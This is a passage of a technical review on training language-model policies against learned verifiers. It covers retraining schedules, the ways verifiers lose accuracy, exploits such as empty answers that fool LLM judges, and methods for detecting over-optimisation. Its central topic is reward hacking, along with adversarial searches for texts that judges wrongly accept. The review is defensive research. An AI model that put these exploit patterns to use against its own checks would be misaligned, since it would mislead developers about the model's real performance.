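On five sets of competition problems, the policy averaged 46.1% after 200 updates, compared with 37.0% when the answer key was the only reward. After 300 updates the average was 49.5%, while the researchers' reproduction of PRIME averaged 44.8%. Both methods update the verifier throughout training, so this difference probably comes more from the type of verifier than from the timing.

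### Automatic labels for harder proofs

Frequent updates are expensive when experts have to provide the labels. Shao and colleagues trained DeepSeekMath-V2 (released in November 2025) in rounds and gradually automated the labelling.

Shao and colleagues' verifier writes a critique of a proof and then scores it 0, 0.5 or 1. In its initial training, its reward was 1 minus the gap between its score and the expert's, provided it followed the required format. A verifier could therefore get the full reward by giving a flawed proof the right score while describing a flaw that didn't exist. To prevent this, experts also graded a set of critiques, and Shao and colleagues trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to check whether the reported flaws were real and justified the score. They then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating.

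The average rating of the critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the proof scores remained as accurate as before. Some of the increase could be over-optimisation, because the meta-verifier gave these ratings and the verifier had been trained to raise them.

As the policy improved, its mistakes became subtler and took experts longer to find. Shao and colleagues therefore developed an automatic procedure for labelling new proofs:

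1. The verifier writes many independent critiques of the proof.
2. Several meta-verifier checks assess each critique that reports a flaw, and the critique counts as valid if most of them confirm it.
3. If enough of the critiques with the lowest score are valid, the proof gets that score.
4. If no critique reports a real flaw, the proof gets a score of 1.
5. In all other cases, the procedure discards the proof or sends it to experts.

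This works because checking a reported flaw is easier than finding one, and repeated attempts make finding one more likely. If 5% of the verifier's critiques catch a certain flaw, 64 independent critiques have a 96% chance of catching it at least once. The automatic labels can therefore be more accurate than a single critique, which lets the verifier learn from its own best critiques. In the last two rounds, the automatic labels completely replaced human ones. Shao and colleagues report that the automatic labels agreed well with experts in quality checks.

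Retraining can reinforce a blind spot that the verifier shares with its labels. If only one in a thousand of the verifier's critiques identifies a flaw, 64 critiques have a 6% chance of finding it. The flawed proof will then usually get a score of 1, and retraining will make the verifier more likely to accept it. A policy that finds this kind of proof will produce more of them, and each will add another false label. Good average agreement with experts doesn't rule this out, because if such proofs make up 1% of the total, the labels can agree with experts 99% of the time and still be wrong about all of them.

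*Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* found signs of this problem in image models, where a verifier trained on its own labels agreed less and less with outside judges. DeepSeekMath-V2 had more protection because its verifier and meta-verifier both started with expert grades. Experts also confirmed the quality of its final competition proofs. But two rounds without human labels are a short test, so it would be sensible to have experts regularly check proofs that the verifier rates highly.

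Wolf and colleagues returned to the original policy, but Shao and colleagues trained the verifier first in each round and then started the policy from the verifier's weights. From the second round on, their verifier started from a model that combined the previous round's skills in proving and checking.

Experiments by Chen and colleagues support starting the policy from the verifier. Three models trained only to judge their own solutions solved about as many problems as models trained to solve them, with averages within 1.5 percentage points of each other. Training models to solve problems improved their judging less reliably, changing the three models' accuracy at judging another model's solutions by +0.4, −4.6 and +4.4 points. A verifier that starts from an improved policy therefore still needs its own training.

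### Extra training when the verifier falls behind

Updates can be made as needed instead of on a fixed schedule. Han, Hu and Liu (2026), in *Backpropagating Verifier Rewards Through Continuous Flow Language Models*, give the verifier extra training when its predictions start to become less accurate on the current policy's answers. Their policy is a small language model that begins with random noise and refines a whole answer over many steps. The verifier, which they call a critic, predicts from a partly refined answer whether the final one will be correct.

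At each iteration, the policy trains to raise the critic's prediction. It then writes 32 new answers, a program labels them, and the critic trains for two steps on a store of the 16,384 most recent examples. Every ten iterations, Han and colleagues measure the critic's AUC on the newest 256 examples. If the AUC is below 0.9, the critic trains for eight more steps before the policy continues. The store covers the last 512 iterations and the AUC test covers only the last eight, so the critic keeps learning from older policies' answers but has to perform well on the current policy's.

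This setup is close to continuous retraining against a score-maximising policy, since the program's labels train only the critic. On a puzzle in which four numbers must make 24, the policy's accuracy rose from 44.0% to 57.5%. When Han and colleagues stopped updating the critic, accuracy peaked at 49.3% and then fell to 0.5%, while the critic's predictions approached certainty.

Updating more of the critic did not help. Normally, only the critic's small output network kept learning while the policy trained. When Han and colleagues updated the rest of the critic as well, the policy finished at 49.3%. This may be because the policy's target then changed too quickly.

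The experiment shows that updating the critic was essential, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the AUC rule. A high AUC also doesn't guarantee that the critic is calibrated.

### Choosing a schedule

| Method | Source of labels | When the verifier learns | Where the policy starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | Comparisons of clips | Throughout training | Continues |
| Wolf and colleagues | A large reward model | Once per round | The original policy worked best |
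| PRIME | A checker of final answers | Every batch | Continues |
| Hong and colleagues | A checker and an assistant model | Every step | Continues |
| *RL Tango* | An answer key | After every three policy updates | Continues |
| Shao and colleagues | Experts, then automatic labels | Once per round | From the new verifier |
| Han and colleagues | A program | Every iteration, with extra steps if AUC is low | Continues |

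None of these experiments compares rounds with continuous updates on the same task, so the choice depends mostly on the cost of labels. If a program can label solutions immediately, continuous updates let developers correct the verifier before the policy comes to rely on an exploit, and the policy seldom needs a restart. Rounds are more practical when experts have to label solutions, and shorter rounds reduce the risk that the policy ends up unable to recover.

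A sensible default is to add new rollouts to the old ones, balance correct and incorrect solutions, and save earlier versions of the policy in case it needs to restart. Developers can update the verifier more often when the policy is changing quickly.

The evidence for continuous updates is weakest for problems without an answer key, where a learned verifier is most useful. PRIME, Cooper and *RL Tango* all used answer keys for the problems the policy was training on. In Cooper the verifier could see the correct answer, and in *RL Tango* the key also contributed directly to the policy's reward. Han and colleagues came closer to training on the score alone, but they used small models and puzzles that a program can check. For proofs and other problems without a key, the main success is DeepSeekMath-V2, which trained in rounds and began with expert labels.

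## When does retraining on fresh rollouts fail?

Retraining fails when the fresh rollouts lack the mistakes the verifier needs to learn about, or when the labels don't record them. It can also fail when each new verifier changes the policy's behaviour so much that neither stabilises. Kirchner and colleagues found that very small verifiers and verifiers as large as the policy gained less from retraining. Wolf and colleagues found that policies rarely recovered once they had over-optimised. The failures below can occur even when the verifier is a suitable size and the policy hasn't over-optimised.

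### Mistakes that disappear from the data

As a policy improves, it stops making some mistakes, so its new rollouts contain few examples of them. A verifier trained only on those rollouts may lose the ability to reject these mistakes. This does no harm while the policy avoids them, but they can return when developers restart the policy from its original weights or use the verifier with another model.

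In *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits*, Cieślak and Łubiński (2026) study this problem for verifiers that check one of several requirements. In one example, a solution to a grade-school mathematics problem succeeds only if its final answer is correct and in a box. One verifier checks only for the box. Developers might monitor that verifier on fresh rollouts by computing its AUC against overall success.

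Let q be the share of failed solutions that do have a box. A perfect box checker gives every success a score of 1. It gives 0 to failed solutions without a box, so successes always outscore them. Failed solutions with a box also score 1, and these ties count as half. The perfect checker's AUC is therefore

(1 − q) × 1 + q × ½ = 1 − q/2.

Training raised the share of solutions with a box from 42% to 98% and the share that succeeded from 30% to 65%. It also raised q from 0.16 to 0.96, because nearly all of the remaining failures were boxed wrong answers. A perfect checker's AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.52, although the checker had not changed. A learned checker's AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.51, even though it still ranked successes above unboxed failures more than 99% of the time.

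For an imperfect verifier, the formula becomes

AUC = (1 − q) × A_own + q × A_cross,

where A_own is the chance that a success outscores a failure without a box, and A_cross is the chance that it outscores a failure with one. Developers who know q and the AUC can work out limits on A_own. At the start of training, A_own had to be at least 0.90. By the end, any value from 0 to 1 was possible, so the AUC contained no information about how well the verifier detected missing boxes.

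The worse of two verifiers can have the higher AUC. A verifier that makes some errors on its own requirement, but whose score partly predicts the other one, has a lower A_own and a higher A_cross, and A_cross counts for more as q grows. Cieślak and Łubiński found this with a policy that designs engines, which must be feasible to build and meet a mass target. At a q of 0.97, a learned feasibility checker had an AUC of 0.532, and an exact one had 0.515. This reversal did not happen with the boxes, because the learned box checker's score carried no useful information about the answers.

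### Retraining after the mistakes have gone

A developer who saw a verifier's AUC fall from 0.92 to 0.52 might well retrain it. Cieślak and Łubiński tested the effects of retraining with two language models, Llama and Phi, that design programs for processing heart recordings. Each program must run within limits on time, processor cycles and memory. The original verifiers, trained on the starting policies' designs, checked these limits perfectly.

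After further training, the policies produced few designs that broke the limits. The share of Llama's usable sets of designs with no such failure rose from 13% to 100%, and Phi's share rose from 36% to between 64% and 72%. The researchers then retrained two types of verifier on the new designs, in three ways. The table gives the verifiers' AUC for detecting broken limits in the starting policies' designs.

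| Data for retraining | Llama, neural network | Llama, decision trees | Phi, neural network | Phi, decision trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| New designs, labelled for overall success | 0.883 | 0.567 | 0.908 | 0.519 |
| New designs, labelled for the limits | 0.999 | 0.765 | 0.994 | 1.000 |
| The same, plus as many old designs | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

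Retraining on labels for overall success damaged the verifier most. A design that stays within the limits but fails for another reason gets a label of 0, so the verifier learns to predict something other than compliance with the limits. Labelling each design by whether it stayed within the limits avoided most of the damage, but in one case the AUC still dropped to 0.765 because the new designs included too few failures. Adding designs from the starting policies prevented the damage in all four cases.

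When filtering sets of 16 designs, the verifiers retrained on overall success also let through more designs that broke the limits, by 1 to 6 percentage points. Cieślak and Łubiński also calculated the effect of retraining a verifier on overall success whenever its AUC against overall success fell by at least 0.05. Under this rule, developers would have retrained all four verifiers, although none needed it, and the average AUC for the limits would have fallen from 1.000 to 0.719.

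A smaller test on online comments suggests that the type of example matters more than the number. A verifier that had to recognise annoyance had an AUC of 0.545 when its data included only eight annoyed comments. Adding 80 random comments raised the AUC to 0.550, while adding 80 annoyed ones raised it to 0.606. This is evidence against the explanation that old designs helped only by providing more data, which was also a possible explanation for the results of Wolf and colleagues. However, the researchers chose this test after seeing earlier results, so it is weaker evidence than an experiment planned in advance.

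The AUC is misleading only when the verifier is meant to check a single requirement and developers judge it against overall success on the current policy's outputs. This causes harm if they then use the result to choose or retrain verifiers. They can avoid the problem by labelling the requirement itself and testing on data that still include failures to meet it. Old failures are useful for this too, because at a q of 0.96, a random sample of 100 failed solutions contains only about four without a box.

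A verifier of overall correctness, such as Kirchner and colleagues', does not have this monitoring problem, but its training data can still lose examples of old mistakes. Sampling from all of the policy's checkpoints, as they did, should help prevent that. Cieślak and Łubiński retrained small classifiers rather than language models, and did not train any policy online against a retrained verifier, so the size of the damage may be different in Kirchner and colleagues' loop.

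### Exploits that remain after hardening

Developers can also search for exploits themselves and fine-tune the verifier to reject them, which is called hardening. Li, Wu and Liu (2025), in *AdvJudge-Zero*, tested this on language-model judges that see the correct answer and reply yes or no. They used language models' word predictions to find short texts that a judge would accept in place of a solution. They then fine-tuned each judge on 10,000 examples, half correct answers and half a mixture of exploits and realistic wrong answers.

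A test of this result in training used a 30-billion-parameter judge as the reward for a half-billion-parameter policy, with ten runs for each version of the judge. Each run produced 8,000 solutions to competition problems. The original judge wrongly accepted an average of 655 solutions per run, and five runs collapsed, meaning it wrongly accepted at least 200 solutions in each. The hardened judge wrongly accepted an average of 42 per run, and none collapsed. On grade-school problems, hardening cut the number of collapses from three to none.

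The protection extended beyond the exploits used for hardening. Most of the wrong solutions that the original judge accepted were empty answers, an exploit the policies had discovered on their own. Across both sets of problems, accepted empty answers fell from 11,594 to 74.

Li and colleagues repeated their search with a different random seed and found exploits that still worked against four hardened judges. They collected 3,954 new pieces of text and measured how often at least one of them fooled each judge. The average rates were 8.75%, 10.25%, 12.25% and 31%. The 10.25% rate was for the judge used in the training runs, up from 0.4% in an earlier test on exploits it had not trained on. Part of this increase may come from the larger number of attempts, because the earlier test used only 572 pieces of text.

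These rates describe a worst case, in which the attacker can try thousands of exploits, each replacing the whole solution. When the researchers searched for new exploits using the word predictions of two hardened judges, they found none that worked. Their policies did not find the remaining weaknesses either, but a larger policy or a longer run might.

A verifier can resist known exploits and still fail as a reward. Without any hardening, another verifier was fooled in fewer than 4% of cases on each of four benchmarks, but all five training runs that used it as the reward collapsed. When a solution broke off before reaching an answer, the verifier often made up an answer in its reasoning and then approved the solution. The search for exploits had looked for short pieces of text and missed this weakness.

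The variety of exploits in the training data can matter more than their number. Without hardening, one judge had a false-positive rate of 30% on unseen exploits. Hardening it on ten exploits of nine different kinds cut the rate to 4%. Hardening on the ten exploits that had fooled judges most often raised it to 98%, and hardening on 50 exploits, 41 of which belonged to two kinds, raised it to almost 100%. A collapsed policy is likely to produce similarly one-sided data, since it repeats whatever exploit it has found. Retraining on its rollouts may therefore do little to help the verifier detect other exploits, or even make it more likely to accept them. However, a second judge did well with any number of exploits, and each result came from a single fine-tuning run.

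Li and colleagues did not test repeated hardening, so it is unclear whether the remaining weaknesses would shrink with each round. There is little other evidence. Gupta and Joshi found only seven studies that tested a defence against such exploits during reinforcement learning, each on one task or a few models.

### Policies that outgrow the verifier

Mistakes can also become harder to detect without being repeatable exploits. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 language models solve problems and check one another's solutions without an answer key. On mathematics problems, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model rejected 68% of the wrong solutions written by an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, but only 17% of those written by Qwen3-32B, a much stronger problem-solver.

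The comparison covered only problems that every model had got wrong at least once, so it did not simply compare weak models' failures on easy problems with strong models' failures on hard ones. The difference seems to come from the kinds of mistakes the models make. Weak models often contradict themselves or make other surface errors. Strong models may overlook a case early on and then reason consistently from there, producing a well-structured solution with a wrong answer. When Zhou and colleagues had another language model look for surface errors, it found fewer in the stronger models' solutions.

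Such a decline would weaken the training signal. Suppose the verifier accepts 95% of correct solutions from both models. J, the difference between its acceptance rates for correct and incorrect solutions, would then fall from 0.63 to 0.12. Even if all of its errors were random, less than a fifth of the original signal would remain.

A larger verifier does not always solve the problem. Zhou and colleagues compared GPT-4o with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model as verifiers and found that the gap between them narrowed when stronger models generated the solutions. For strong models, filtering out rejected solutions raised accuracy by at most about 10 percentage points with either verifier.

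On hard problems, verifiers can make the opposite error and reject correct solutions. Gupta and Joshi report from the same study that this happened to 49% of correct solutions to the hardest quarter of problems, compared with 0.6% for the easiest quarter. Verifiers often work out their own answer and compare it with the solution's, which goes wrong when they can't solve the problem. A policy that starts to solve problems beyond the verifier's ability may therefore receive little reward for them.

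Retraining on labelled rollouts shows the verifier the stronger policy's mistakes and its correct solutions to hard problems. This should help, but only if the verifier can learn to tell them apart. Bai and colleagues' updated reward model was still less accurate on newer policies' responses than on the original policy's.

Zhou and colleagues compared separate models and did not retrain any verifier, so their figures don't show how quickly a verifier's accuracy falls as a policy trains. The closest evidence comes from PRIME's developers, who found, according to Gupta and Joshi, that a process reward model trained in advance lost accuracy as reinforcement learning continued.

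### Labels that check less than developers want

Retraining can only correct mistakes that the labels identify. Final-answer labels mark a solution as correct if its answer is right, even when its reasoning is invalid, as in the kennel problem. Each round of retraining adds more of these labels, so the verifier may match them more closely while learning to accept bad reasoning.

Suppose that 40% of a policy's solutions are valid, 5% reach the right answer through invalid reasoning, and 55% have a wrong answer. Training then removes all the wrong answers and leaves the other two groups in the same proportion. The policy now gets every answer right, but 11% of its solutions are invalid. No solution is now labelled negative, so retraining can't reduce that share. If invalid shortcuts are easier to learn than valid reasoning, the share may even grow.

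This is the same mechanism as in the box example. The two requirements are a correct final answer and valid reasoning, so q is the share of solutions failing at least one requirement that still have the correct answer. Because q rises from 8% to 100%, the AUC of a perfect answer checker, measured against what developers want, falls from 0.96 to 0.5.

An OpenAI experiment in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) suggests that such labels also make a verifier worse at picking right answers. The researchers trained three groups of small verifiers on the same sets of solutions to competition problems and changed only the labels. The first group's labels were based on final answers. The other two groups' labels came from a large verifier trained on human judgements of individual steps, which labelled each solution as a whole for the second group and each step for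 the third.

Lightman and colleagues had each small verifier choose the best of up to 500 solutions. Verifiers in the second group chose noticeably better than those trained on final answers, although the test counted only final answers. The researchers attribute this to the large verifier's better labels for solutions that reach the right answer through invalid reasoning. The third group did best, probably because step labels show where a solution goes wrong. The researchers caution that their problem set may exaggerate the weakness of final-answer labels.

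Step labels are expensive and contain errors. Lightman and colleagues collected about 800,000 of them from people, covering 75,000 solutions. Gupta and Joshi cite an estimate that about 20% of these labels are wrong.

Program tests and formal proofs can also check too little. Gupta and Joshi report that when researchers gave a popular set of programming problems 80 times as many tests, the share of problems that models appeared to solve fell by as much as 28.9%. Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement expresses the intended problem. A verifier retrained on labels from either kind of check inherits the gaps in that check.

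### Why retraining may never settle

Retraining is easiest to trust if the verifier and policy eventually stop changing each other. In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues worked out when this happens for predictions that influence the outcomes they predict. Their example is a bank that predicts a high risk of default and so charges the customer more interest, which makes default more likely. Wolf and colleagues applied this theory to reward models, whose scores influence what the policy writes.

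Let θ stand for the verifier's parameters and D(θ) for the distribution of labelled rollouts after a policy has trained against that verifier. Each round of retraining chooses the next parameters as

θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimises the average loss ℓ(Z; θ) over rollouts Z from D(θₜ).

In these terms, a verifier is stable if retraining gives the same θ again. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining reaches a stable point under three conditions:

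- The loss is strongly convex, so it has a single lowest point and rises around it with a curvature of at least γ.
- The loss is smooth, so a small change in the parameters or the data changes its slope by at most β times as much.
- The data are not too sensitive to the model. If the parameters change by some distance, the distribution of rollouts moves by at most ε times that distance.

They measure movement between distributions by how far one would have to shift probability, on average, to turn one into the other. Retraining converges if

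ε < γ/β,

and the distance to the stable point then shrinks by a factor of at least εβ/γ each round, so a factor of 0.5 would halve it. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, stresses that the guarantee disappears if any of the three conditions fails. Retraining may still converge in such cases, but Perdomo and colleagues show that it can also fail to.

Neural verifiers don't meet the first condition, because many different settings of a network's parameters can produce the same scores. This may not be the main obstacle, since *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) proves a version of the result that needs the loss to be strongly convex in the model's predictions, as a squared penalty is, but not in its parameters. Retraining then converges to a stable model or to a small region around one, but the theorem needs a stronger assumption about how little the data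 change when the model changes.

Policies trained by reinforcement learning are unlikely to respond gently to a change in scores. As the worked example showed, a small change can greatly alter what they write. The neural-network theorem measures the change in the policy with the chi-squared divergence, which grows especially fast when one policy writes something that another almost never does. If one policy writes an exploit half the time and the other writes it once in a billion attempts, the divergence is about 250 million.

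Retraining could make the verifier and policy cycle instead of improve. Suppose the verifier can detect only whether a solution ends with a line checking the answer. The starting policy writes this line mainly in careful solutions, which are right 90% of the time, so the verifier scores solutions with the line 0.9 and all others 0.6. The next policy learns to add the line in place of careful work, and only 30% of its solutions are right. A verifier trained on these rollouts alone scores solutions with the line 0.3, so the policy after that avoids it. The few solutions that still have the line are again careful ones, so the next verifier scores them 0.9 again.

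Keeping old data can stop this cycle. If the verifier trains on 100 early solutions with the line and 1,000 later ones, 35% of all these solutions are right. The score stays below 0.6, and raising it again would take many new careful solutions. But the verifier now scores those careful solutions too low, so ending the cycle doesn't guarantee a good result. Perdomo and colleagues similarly distinguish a stable model from the model that performs best once people have responded to it.

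Theory also gives some support to keeping old data. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that if at least a share α of the data does not react to the model, the condition relaxes to

ε < γ / ((1 − α)β).

If half of the training data stay fixed, the other half can be twice as sensitive to changes in the verifier without breaking the stability condition. By this reasoning, including a fixed set of rollouts from the starting policy would make retraining more stable, but the condition could still fail if the policy responds sharply enough to the verifier.

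Lightman and colleagues found that repeatedly retraining a verifier can be unstable even with a fixed policy and no reinforcement learning. A small verifier scored 1,000 solutions per problem and selected mostly wrong ones that it rated highly. A larger verifier then labelled them for use as training data. This method was about 2.6 times as efficient as random selection. But when they repeatedly retrained the small verifier on all the labelled data, the process became unstable for reasons they could not identify, and the verifiers trained on the resulting data were no better than before.

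Feedback is one possible explanation, because the small verifier's errors influenced which solutions it would learn from next. But instability is not inevitable. In their main project, Lightman and colleagues retrained a much larger verifier between ten rounds of human labelling, and the final version picked a correct solution to 78% of test problems. They could not tell how much retraining had contributed, because human labelling was too expensive to repeat the project without retraining.

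## How can over-optimisation be noticed and limited between verifier updates?

Developers can notice over-optimisation by checking some of the policy's current solutions against labels that don't come from the verifier. The verifier's own scores can't serve as a warning, because they rise whether the policy is getting better or worse. Developers can limit the damage by stopping early, combining several verifiers or relying on a trusted check where they have one. These measures usually leave some exploits that would still raise the verifier's score with more training.

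### Why the verifier's scores are not enough

Suppose a verifier accepts two kinds of solution, A and B. During training, A falls from 45% to 36% of the policy's solutions and B rises from 5% to 54%, so the acceptance rate rises from 50% to 90%. Accuracy has risen from 5% to 54% if only B is correct, but fallen from 45% to 36% if only A is correct. The verifier's verdicts are the same in both cases.

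Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove a general version of this in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* for a fixed verifier that never rejects a correct solution. Even a record of every problem, solution, verdict and policy probability from training looks the same whether all the accepted solutions are correct or some are exploits, so any alarm based on it goes off equally often in both cases. They also prove that no method using only this record can guarantee fewer exploits without losing correct solutions.

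These results assume that only the verdicts indicate which solutions are correct. Someone who reads the accepted solutions and finds them blank has information the verdicts don't contain.

If p is the acceptance rate and q is the share of accepted solutions that are exploits, accuracy is p(1 − q). It falls when

p × (rate of increase of q) > (1 − q) × (rate of increase of p).

Exploits can reinforce their own growth, because the larger their share of the accepted solutions, the more they influence each update. The outcome therefore depends on their starting share. In a small simulation, accuracy rose along with acceptance when q started at 10%, rose and then fell when q started at 30%, and fell throughout when q started at 50%.

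### Adding a few trusted labels

Moya and colleagues also trained a language model with half a billion parameters to replace digits according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint with those two digits right and earlier ones wrong. At the start, about 30% of the model's solutions were correct and 30% were exploits. After ordinary training, the verifier accepted 99.4% of solutions to test problems, but only 2.2% were correct.

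They then audited some of the accepted solutions to find out which were correct, and used the results to correct each update. The correction makes the audited exploits less likely, but leaves out any change that would affect how fast the acceptance rate grows. Since every accepted solution is either correct or an exploit, the probability that exploits lose goes to correct solutions. Accuracy reached 97.2% when they audited every accepted solution and 95.2% when they audited a quarter of them.

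This exploit was easy to find because it made up half of the accepted solutions from the start. If only one accepted solution in a thousand is an exploit, 250 audits have a 22% chance of including one. Having experts audit a quarter of all accepted solutions would also be expensive.

### A panel of judges that training does not use

When trusted labels are scarce, other language models can be used to check the verifier's scores. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) tested this on open-ended medical and science questions. Each question had a rubric, a weighted list of criteria such as facts the answer should mention. One language model judged which criteria an answer met, and the policy's reward was the weighted share of criteria met.

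In one experiment, a 7-billion-parameter policy was trained with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 training steps, a panel of three more capable models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) used the same rubrics to grade the policy's answers to 300 test questions. The panel's grades did not affect the reward.

The main measure, the *exploitation rate*, is the weighted share of newly credited criteria that all three panel members reject. A criterion is newly credited if the training judge credits it now but did not at the previous checkpoint. For example, if the judge newly credits 200 equally weighted criteria and all three panel members reject 80 of them, the rate is 40%.

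| Training judge | Exploitation rate, medical | Exploitation rate, science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With the weak judge, the policy's reward rose sharply while the panel's score improved much less and levelled off. With the strong judge, the two scores rose together. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same increase of about 25 percentage points with the weak judge on medical questions. Results on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, were consistent with the panel's scores. The policy trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the policy trained with the strong judge was still improving at the end.

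The trend in the exploitation rate is more informative than its level, because a noisy judge can mark a criterion as newly met by chance. This may explain why the rate was already 39% at the first measurement.

The errors were mostly ordinary misjudgements. In 36% of them, the judge gave credit for a multi-part criterion when the answer met only some of the parts. In 35% it credited something the answer had only implied or left out, and in 29% it accepted a related but different point. These proportions hardly changed during training and were nearly the same for both judges, although the weak judge made about seven times as many errors.

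### When the panel makes the same mistakes

The exploitation rate misses any error that even one panel member shares with the training judge. Such errors may be common, since language models tend to make similar mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, compared nine models from seven families with the majority view of 100 people on questions about whether one sentence follows from another. If the average correlation between two judges' errors is φ, the number of independent votes that k judges are worth is

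k / (1 + (k − 1)φ).

Nine judges with a φ of 0.39 are equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. With the same correlation, three judges would be equivalent to 1.7, and a panel of any size to at most 2.6. When all nine judges agreed, they were right 91% of the time, whereas independent judges would almost always have been right. The test was designed to include questions on which people disagree, so agreement between judges may be more reliable on clear-cut mathematics.

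A panel can also miss flaws in the rubric, because every member applies it. The panel preferred the medical answers of the policy trained with the strong judge to the original policy's on 86% of questions when it used the rubric. Without the rubric, it preferred the original policy's answers on 78%. The trained policy's answers were more complete, but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, and less than 9% penalised errors or unwanted content.

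### Testing on held-out problems

A more reliable check uses labelled problems that neither the verifier nor the policy trains on. At regular checkpoints, developers sample the current policy's solutions to these problems, score them with the verifier and grade them with the answer key. An audit before training, like the one Arunkumar and colleagues designed, can't replace this check, because the policy may later write solutions that the audit didn't include.

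Developers should compare accuracy with the average score as well as with earlier accuracy. In the worked example, accuracy and the average score still agree at k = 10, but at k = 50 the average score is 0.91 and accuracy is 0.78. A standard statistical test would need about 70 labelled rollouts to detect that gap. Labelling extra solutions from among the highest-scoring ones also helps, since exploits are concentrated there.

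The scores of a verifier trained on pairs aren't probabilities, so developers can track accuracy and AUC instead, or fit a conversion to probabilities and check it on new rollouts. Balaji's experiments showed that a threshold fitted before selection may no longer hold afterwards.

The number of labels needed depends mostly on the size of the fall. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives standard formulas for the uncertainty in a comparison between two models, which also work for two checkpoints of one policy. Suppose developers want an 80% chance of detecting a fall and a 5% chance of a false alarm. With one rollout per problem, they need roughly

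n = 6.2 × V / (size of the fall)²

problems, where V is the variance of the difference between the two results on a problem. If the checkpoints answer different problems, V is a(1 − a) + b(1 − b) for accuracies a and b. If they answer the same problems, V is smaller, because both tend to fail on the hard ones.

| Fall in accuracy | Different problems at each checkpoint | Same problems, correlation 0.5 |
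|---|---|---|
| 70% to 50% | 70 | 35 |
| 70% to 60% | 280 | 140 |
| 70% to 65% | 1,080 | 540 |
| 70% to 68% | 6,600 | 3,300 |

Several hundred problems can therefore reveal a serious decline, but not a change of one or two points. Sampling more rollouts per problem also reduces noise. In one of Miller's examples, sampling four instead of one halves the variance of a single model's measured accuracy.

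Frequent testing increases the risk of false alarms. If each of 20 independent tests has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. Keeping the overall chance near 5% takes about twice as many problems. Developers should treat several rollouts on one problem as a group, because counting them as independent makes the results look more certain than they are. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40 to 60% too small. If the true standard error is twice the reported one, developers need four times as many problems to reach the reported precision.

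When a program can grade answers, these numbers are manageable. If an expert needs 15 minutes to grade a proof, grading 540 takes 135 hours per checkpoint. Language-model judges can reduce the work, but not always by much. Kohli cites Dorner and colleagues, who proved that a judge no more capable than the model it evaluates can at best halve the number of trusted labels needed. Wan and colleagues found a similar trade-off among robot verifiers, where checks that use fewer resources and run more often tend to be less informative about whether the robot has done its task.

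### Stopping early

The simplest response to a fall in held-out accuracy is to stop training and return to the best checkpoint. Held-out accuracy is a more direct guide than the geometric rule described earlier, which often stops training too soon. If developers choose the best of many checkpoints, its measured accuracy will be partly due to luck, so they should measure it again on new problems.

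Mahmoud and colleagues also found a stopping signal that doesn't require a panel. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, sampled answers, and measured how much less likely the policy would be to write them without the rubric. In all four main runs, this gap reached its minimum within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. With the weak judge, the training reward kept rising until the end or close to it, so it didn't indicate when to stop. The signal depends on the policy understanding the rubric, and they ran each setting only once.

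Stopping early can't make up for a poor verifier. On HealthBench, the policy trained with the weak judge scored 0.293 at its peak, while the one trained with the strong judge reached 0.316.

### Ensembles and pessimistic scores

Developers can also make the score harder to exploit by training several verifiers and combining their scores. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) compared three ways to do this for preference reward models: taking the mean, taking the lowest score, and subtracting a penalty for disagreement from the mean. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that all three follow from one formula,

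combined score = −β log(average of exp(−score/β)).

It gives the mean score when β is very large and the lowest score when β is close to 0. In between, it is roughly the mean score minus 1/(2β) times the variance of the scores.

Suppose three verifiers score a good solution 0.90, 0.88 and 0.86, and an exploit 0.99, 0.98 and 0.70.

| Rule | Good solution | Exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.88 | 0.89 |
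| Lowest score | 0.86 | 0.70 |
| Formula with β = 0.1 | 0.88 | 0.80 |

The mean still favours the exploit, but the more pessimistic rules don't. If all three verifiers gave the exploit 0.99, every rule would favour it.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that ensembles reduced over-optimisation, especially when their members had been pretrained separately. Some exploits still worked because every member made the same error. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) explains that averaging removes independent errors, and the policy then adapts to the errors that remain.

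Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that neither the scores of an ensemble's judges nor their disagreements can reveal an error they all share. In their tests, four judges were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. In another test, five judges scored 32 solutions from a weak model to each of 120 grade-school problems. Choosing the solution with the highest average score gave a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than single judges did on average. None of the five other ways of choosing, including ranking solutions by their lowest score, clearly beat the average. The gain is modest given that running five similar verifiers takes about five times as much compute as running one.

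In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) get a pessimistic score with less compute. They train a small network to predict a reward model's internal activations on ordinary solutions. They then subtract the prediction error from the reward, because the predictions tend to be worse for unusual solutions. This takes about as much compute as scoring each solution a second time.

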